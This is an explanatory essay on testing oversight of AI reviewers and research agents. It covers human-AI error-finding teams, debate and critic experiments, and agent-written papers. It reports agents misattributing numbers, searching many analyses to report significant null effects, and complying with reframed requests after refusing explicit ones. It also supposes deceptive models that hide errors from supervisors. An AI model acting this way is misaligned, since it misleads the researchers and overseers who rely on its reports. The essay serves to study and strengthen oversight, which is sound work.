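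Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, tested a newer model without a team. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 a claim from a published study, the article and a data set, and it had to write and run its own code to test the claim. It did this five times for each of 180 studies. It produced no usable estimate for 11 studies, and for the other 169 it reached the original conclusion in 80% of cases.

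Matching the size of the effect was harder. Holtdirk and colleagues measured this with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. The model's average *d* was within 0.05 of the original in 24% of studies, and within 0.20 in 50%. The full sample includes studies whose original data were unavailable. For those, the model analysed data from a later replication, where a different effect is unsurprising.

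Human researchers had also reanalysed the data for 82 of the studies, as part of a project in which 507 analysts worked on 100 studies over several years. The model reached the original conclusion in 95% of these 82 studies and the humans in 83%. Under the strict rule for effect sizes, the figures were 40% for the model and 28% for the humans. Under the looser rule, they were 65% and 66%.

Holtdirk and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model outperformed the human analysts. The humans could choose any defensible analysis, while the model had to test the stated claim. The model's effect sizes also correlated more strongly with the published ones (0.46) than with those of the independent human analysts (0.11).

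A more basic problem for a test of oversight is that agreement with published findings can't distinguish a careful checker from a credulous one. A program that reported support for every claim without opening the data would match the original conclusion 100% of the time, so an experimenter would have to include studies whose findings are known to be wrong. Somewhat reassuringly, asking the model to be sceptical instead of supportive changed the strict match rate by only four percentage points. It is harder to interpret why the rate was 24% with the full paper and 22% with only the abstract. Perhaps the claim and the data were enough to suggest the right analysis, or perhaps the model remembered some of the studies.

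### Why a team can do worse than its best member

People working with a model did better than either people or the model alone in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 trial, but not in the ChatGPT experiment.

Bowman and colleagues paired people who couldn't do the task well with a model that was somewhat better at it, whereas the social scientists were already good at reproduction and had an assistant much worse than they were. The social scientists could have ignored ChatGPT and worked like the human-only teams. They found fewer major errors than those teams, so having the assistant changed what they did.

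A team's potential gain depends on whether its members miss different things. Kim and colleagues found that about a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human reviewer had raised, which is encouraging for teams of people and AI. Two AI reviewers overlapped more (21%) than two human reviewers did (3%), so a supervisor who already has one AI reviewer may gain less from adding a second than from also reading the paper themselves.

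An invented example shows how a team can lose this gain. Suppose a paper contains ten errors. A person working alone for two hours would find three. An AI reviewer finds six and raises six false alarms. If the two miss errors independently, their combined findings should include 7.2 of the ten on average.

1. **Time.** At ten minutes per flag, checking the AI's 12 flags takes the whole two hours. The person has no time left to search, and the team finds at most six errors.
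2. **Attention.** Even with time to spare, the person may look only where the AI has pointed, or assume that the unflagged parts are fine. The result is the same six.
3. **Misplaced distrust.** If the person wrongly dismisses one correct flag in five, the total drops to 4.8, fewer than the AI found alone.
4. **Misplaced trust.** If the person also accepts two of the six false alarms, the team's report contains 4.8 real errors and two false ones.

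The team's precision is still higher than the AI's, at 71% compared with 50%. Whether the team has done worse than its best member depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed error.

Researchers have measured some of these effects better than others. Because the ChatGPT experiment assigned teams at random, assistance probably caused them to find fewer major errors, but the difference between groups doesn't show how. The extra time that AI-led teams needed was measured directly, although those teams were supposed to leave the work to ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues also measured the time spent per criticism, nine and a half minutes, but their raters were paid and may have been more thorough than a busy supervisor. Bowman and colleagues' trial gives a partial measure of misplaced trust, since pooled answers given with full confidence were wrong 19% of the time.

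The attention explanation is plausible for the ChatGPT experiment, and researchers could test it. If it is right, assisted teams should miss errors mainly in code that ChatGPT called correct or never mentioned, and do as well as human-only teams elsewhere. If time is the problem, they should miss more errors everywhere, especially in whatever they checked last. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a record of what ChatGPT told each team and when.

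As AI reviewers improve, wrongly dismissing their correct flags becomes the team's main problem, and the person's limited attention and time matter less. Opus 5.5 found 96% of errors, which leaves very little for a person to find. Someone who would find 27% alone would add only about one percentage point. If that person rejects more than about 1% of the correct flags, the team finds fewer errors than the AI would alone.

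The person can still remove false alarms and decide which errors matter. This fits the view of the computer scientist James Zou, who in Stanford University's *Exploring AI’s growing role in scientific peer review* (2026) describes AI as strong at spotting errors but limited in judging the significance of research. A 1% limit is more realistic for some errors than for others. A supervisor who is shown that 20 whole-number ratings would have to add up to 71.4 has little reason to reject the flag. When the complaint is that a trial overlooked earlier research, two experts could easily disagree more than 1% of the time.

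## Running an oversight experiment and reading its failures

Testing an oversight method requires the papers and answer key used to score an AI reviewer, plus a supervisor who makes the final decision, because the aim is to measure how much the method improves that decision. The experimenter withholds the consistency checker from the supervisor so that the supervisor can't do the job alone, as sandwiching requires.

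### Four ways to read the same paper

The experiment varies only the help that supervisors get. All of them get a mix of papers with and without an impossible number, have the same time per paper, and are asked which number, if any, can't be right and why.

1. Some supervisors work alone, with the paper and a calculator. Nobody mentions GRIM or the other checks.
2. Some work with an AI critic, a model that has read the paper and lists suspected errors with its reasons.
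3. Some hear a debate between two copies of the model. One picks a number and argues that it can't be right, and the other defends it.
4. Some get the checker and a page of instructions. Their score sets the ceiling.

Suppose a paper reports a mean rating of 3.57 for 20 people. The accusing debater points out that the ratings would have to add up to 71.4, which is impossible if they are whole numbers. The defender replies that each person answered three questions, which makes 60 answers, and 214/60 rounds to 3.57. Both calculations are correct. The supervisor now only has to look up how many questions each person answered, rather than search the whole paper for something to doubt. If the methods section describes one question, the mean is impossible. If it describes three, the mean is possible, and a careless critic might have raised a false alarm.

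The critic tries to help, whereas one of the two debaters always argues for the wrong side. A difference between their scores could therefore come from the debate format or from the dishonest debater. To separate the two, the experimenter can add a group that hears a single adviser argue for a randomly chosen side. *FindTheFlaws* summarises early experiments that made this comparison and found that debates led judges to the truth more often than single advisers did. Judges also did better as the debaters became more capable, but that trend may not last on harder questions, where debaters might rely on hunches they can't explain.

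Each person should take part in only one condition, because anyone who has seen the critic multiply a mean by its group size can do the same when working alone. This requires many participants, since individual reviewers differ so much. A weaker language model can also be the supervisor, and it starts each paper with no memory of the last one. For experiments with a model as supervisor, *FindTheFlaws* recommends tasks on which the supervisor does clearly worse than the model it oversees, and the overseen model does worse than the experts or the answer key.

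### The share of the gap closed

The result for each method is the share of the gap it closes:

share = (assisted − alone) / (with checker − alone).

If supervisors find 30% of the errors alone, 55% with the critic and 95% with the checker, the critic closes 25/65, or 38%, of the gap between working alone and using the checker. The ceiling set by the checker is below 100% because people using it still mistype numbers or apply it to the wrong kind of data.

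With 100 erroneous papers per condition, the margin of error runs from about 21% to 56%. The share is even less stable when the gap is small. If supervisors found 90% of the errors alone, finding one more error in 100 papers would change the share by 20 points.

Scoring supervisors only on their detection rate also rewards those who object to everything. A simple remedy is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. The false-alarm rate here is the share of error-free papers in which the supervisor reports an error. The figures in this table are invented.

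| Condition | Errors found | False alarms | Gap closed, detection only | Gap closed, after subtracting false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 30% | 5% | – | – |
| AI critic | 55% | 15% | 38% | 22% |
| Debate | 50% | 5% | 31% | 29% |
| Checker | 95% | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The critic finds more errors, but the debate scores better on a measure that penalizes false alarms. The experimenter should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

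A share can also be negative, as it would be in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, where people did worse at finding major coding errors with ChatGPT's help. The AI's own score should appear next to the share, because an assisted score of 55% is much less impressive if the critic would find 80% of the errors by itself.

### Why the supervisor has to name the error

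Suppose a supervisor judges 50 papers with an error and 50 without. They reject 40 of the bad papers and 10 of the good ones, so 80% of the verdicts are right. But in 18 of the 40 correct rejections, they object to something other than the error, such as a small sample. The supervisor has found only 22 of the 50 errors, or 44%.

Rejecting papers that look careless works only when the papers with errors look careless, so it fails when an AI writes a tidy paper that contains a wrong number.

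*FindTheFlaws* shows that models can be better at judging whether an argument reaches the right conclusion than at explaining its flaws. Its five groups of data cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts confirmed the correct solutions and marked the errors in the flawed ones. One programming task presents an argument about whether a piece of code works. The best model scored 0.97 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, when judging whether the argument's conclusion was right. When the argument was flawed, the best model explained the flaw correctly only 77% of the time.

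Scores were far lower on 294 arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26% of a similar set. Some of the low scores are probably due to the answer key, since experts often describe the same flaw differently. An impossible mean leaves less room for disagreement, because the scorer only has to check that the supervisor named the conflicting numbers and explained why they conflict.

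Recording reasons also helps explain why a debate fails. If judges do worse on harder papers, they may be confused, or the debaters may be winning with bad arguments. The second problem is more serious, because training debaters to win would then teach them to mislead.

The experimenter can also trace each missed error to the critic or the supervisor. Suppose the critic names 80 of 100 errors, but the supervisor reports only 55 of those 80, or about 69%. Even a perfect critic would then raise the team's detection rate only to about 69%, unless the supervisor became better at recognising correct flags.

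### Papers written by AI agents

Errors in human papers are an imperfect substitute for errors in AI research, so the experimenter should also use papers that AI agents wrote. A major advantage of these papers is that the experimenter can use the agent's code, logs and result files to find where a number came from.

*Beyond fabrication* used these files to trace numbers from a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote 15 research papers. An AI judge passed 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction mistakes. Of the 211 numbers left, 158 came from the right result and 53 had no proper support.

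Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but described something else. One agent gave a single run's result as the average of three runs. Another reported that a quantum circuit had an overhead of 1.57, but the 1.57 in its files was a running time in seconds. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are of this kind.

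Searching the files for the printed value is almost useless, because it accepts 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 received each number in context, together with the three best matches from the files, and still accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The researchers' own program accepted only 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers. It accepts a number only if the surrounding words resemble the label of a matching entry in the files and ten slightly altered versions of the number all match less well. But it also confirms only about a third of the properly supported numbers. When the program and Opus both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases.

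An experimenter could give supervisors the papers and files and withhold the hand-made labels as the answer key. These labels are less reliable than arithmetic. Two annotators agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, but when one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first labels, only 15 labels stayed the same.

An AI judge is a poor substitute for such a key. The official judge passed six of 30 papers, while a second judge, which used a different model and software, passed 12. Each judge mostly gave the same verdict when it graded a paper again, so rerunning one judge would not have revealed the disagreement.

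Error rates also vary widely between agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found mismatches between the paper and the agent's files in 77% of Kimi Code's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 5% of Codex's. All three agents scored lower when the review covered the files as well as the paper. A test that uses papers from only one agent may therefore be far too easy or contain almost no errors to find.

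### Accurate numbers from a selective search

A paper can report every number accurately and still mislead if the agent that wrote it tried many analyses and kept the most striking one. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single planned test would give a significant result 5% of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%. Choosing the best of 15 independent tests would produce a rate of 54%, and choosing the best of 41 would produce 88%. Statcheck will not flag any of these results if the agent copies its output correctly.

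Asher and colleagues ran 640 sessions in 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex worked on four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct, but they complied when the request was reframed as finding an upper-bound estimate by exploring alternative analyses. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, summarise this study and a similar one as showing that ordinary wording, or a hint about the desired direction, changed estimates only modestly. The agents in the zero-effect test probably had more freedom to choose what to analyse.

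Miao and colleagues gave each of their own agents a short statement of belief, for instance for or against immigration, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. They did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged in later rounds. The agents then tended to report a model that suited their belief.

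Reviewers rarely objected to the opposing conclusions. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field rated each of 40 reports, and 31 reports (78%) passed with at least two of the three. The raters saw a summary of the reported analysis, about as detailed as a journal article, but not the other 99 models. They may have judged that one analysis correctly, but they did not have the log. An experimenter could give the log to half the supervisors to see whether it helps.

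Gunsilius and colleagues measure selection by resetting the agent and running it again on many subsamples of the data. They record how often it chooses its original analysis across all subsamples, and how often it does so on subsamples where the *p*-value is at least as favourable as the original one. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 1 if the agent ignores the results. By Bayes' rule, the corrected *p*-value is the reported one times this ratio, so with a ratio of 2, a *p* of .03 becomes .06. The method works only if the agent's behaviour is stable and it reports its analysis accurately.

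Pressure on the agent can also lower accuracy on some tasks without lowering the average. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) included tasks that were impossible because the data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. When the prompt pushed for confirmation, accuracy on these tasks fell from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex, although accuracy over all tasks did not fall. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, 2026) found no clear effect. A biased prompt raised the number of runs that supported the hypothesis from two to five out of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance. An oversight test should still include papers for which the right answer is that nobody can tell.

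### Tables with no experiment behind them

An agent can also invent an entire dataset. If it makes up 20 whole-number ratings and has a program calculate the mean, standard deviation and *p*-value, the results will pass all the consistency checks. These checks test whether some set of data could produce the reported numbers, and the made-up ratings did produce them.

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) therefore look for subtler signs. They had GPT-4o write 976 papers on language technology with invented results, and compared these with 1,012 recent papers by people. They used a language model to measure how unusual the digits in each table were compared with its headings and row labels. Other measures included how often numbers in a row differed by an amount that also appeared in the table, as happens when researchers report an improvement over an earlier method.

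Given one invented paper and one human paper, the resulting detector ranks the invented one as more suspicious 98.7% of the time. This drops to 88.3% for papers by GPT-5.2, whose papers it had not trained on. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables without seeing the rest of the papers scored 66% on the same measure.

The detector's risk score doesn't prove that a table is invented, and it may partly reflect AI authorship. All the invented tables came from AI and all the real ones from people, so the comparison can't show how the detector would score tables from an AI agent that had run its experiments honestly. The score could help a supervisor decide which papers to examine first, but the experimenter needs the files to decide which tables are invented.

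### From this test to stronger systems

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a future in which models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow. It takes several assumptions to conclude that a method that helps someone find an impossible mean would also help with such code.

Withholding the checking script from supervisors must make them weak in a way that is relevant to scalable oversight. A person who misses an arithmetic error that a script would catch lacks a tool rather than understanding, so experimenters can run the available scripts first and drop every error the scripts find. Better test items have their evidence scattered through the paper, so that the hard part is deciding which facts apply to a number. Even with these items, the supervisor can follow an explanation of the error once someone gives it. That may not be true of a much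 stronger system's work, and choosing harder papers doesn't remove this difference.

The experiment also needs a gap left to close. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's best checker already found 99% of planted errors, and a supervisor with such a critic does best by agreeing with it every time, so the experiment measures obedience. The critic could instead be made to hide or defend the error in some of the papers. If it does so in one paper in five, a supervisor who always agrees will still find about 79% of the errors, but none in the papers where the critic misled them. The experimenter should score those papers separately. Repeating the test with several generations of models and comparable supervisors would show whether the share of the gap closed shrinks as the models improve.

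Honest slips also differ from errors shaped to look right. A typing error can occur anywhere, but a deceptive model could place an error where a reader is most likely to excuse it. *FindTheFlaws* acknowledges that its errors may differ from those of deceptive models. The misattributed numbers in AI-written papers are closer to what a deceptive model might produce, but most look like sloppy record-keeping.

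An experimenter can test this assumption by asking a model to plant impossible means where supervisors will miss them. The model might put one beside a note that some participants skipped questions, which suggests a smaller sample that could make the mean possible. A sentence two pages earlier states that everyone answered that question, so the arithmetic still proves the error. If the critic closes 38% of the gap for randomly placed errors but only 10% for these deliberately hidden ones, the 10% better indicates how well the method would work against a deceptive system.

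The last assumption is that a method tested on work with an answer key will also work where no key exists. The test is most useful here for measuring calibration. If supervisors with a critic are right 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, someone using the same method on work without a key has reason to discount that confidence. The test also shows how often such supervisors dismiss a correct flag. Applying these results assumes that people and models behave similarly on both kinds of task.

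### Judging research proposals

The evidence on models is discouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a question that can't be settled by calculation. The answer key came from four experienced researchers, who scored each group of AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They agreed only 53% of the time at first. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on preferences held with strong confidence. The test kept only the 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, on which people agreed with the key an estimated 77% of the time.

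The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. A random guesser would score at least that high about 4% of the time, and at least one of a dozen random guessers would do so more than a third of the time, so even this score is weak evidence of skill. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

So models can become very good at finding provable errors without becoming much better at judging research. The comparison doesn't directly test oversight, because the models worked alone and choosing a promising proposal is a different skill from finding a mistake. Some of the failure may also come from a correctable habit. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how closely each one answers it. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that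 answered different questions.

A more direct test would run the critic and debate conditions on TASTE itself and compare the share of the gap closed there with the share closed on statistical errors. TASTE is currently too small for that comparison. If a model scores 60% alone and people score 77%, the gap is 17 points, and the margin of error on a single score from 92 pairs is about ten points, so a method that closed half the gap would be hard to tell from one that did nothing. Detecting that improvement reliably would take roughly 500 pairs in each condition, all with labels that experienced researchers had discussed and agreed on.
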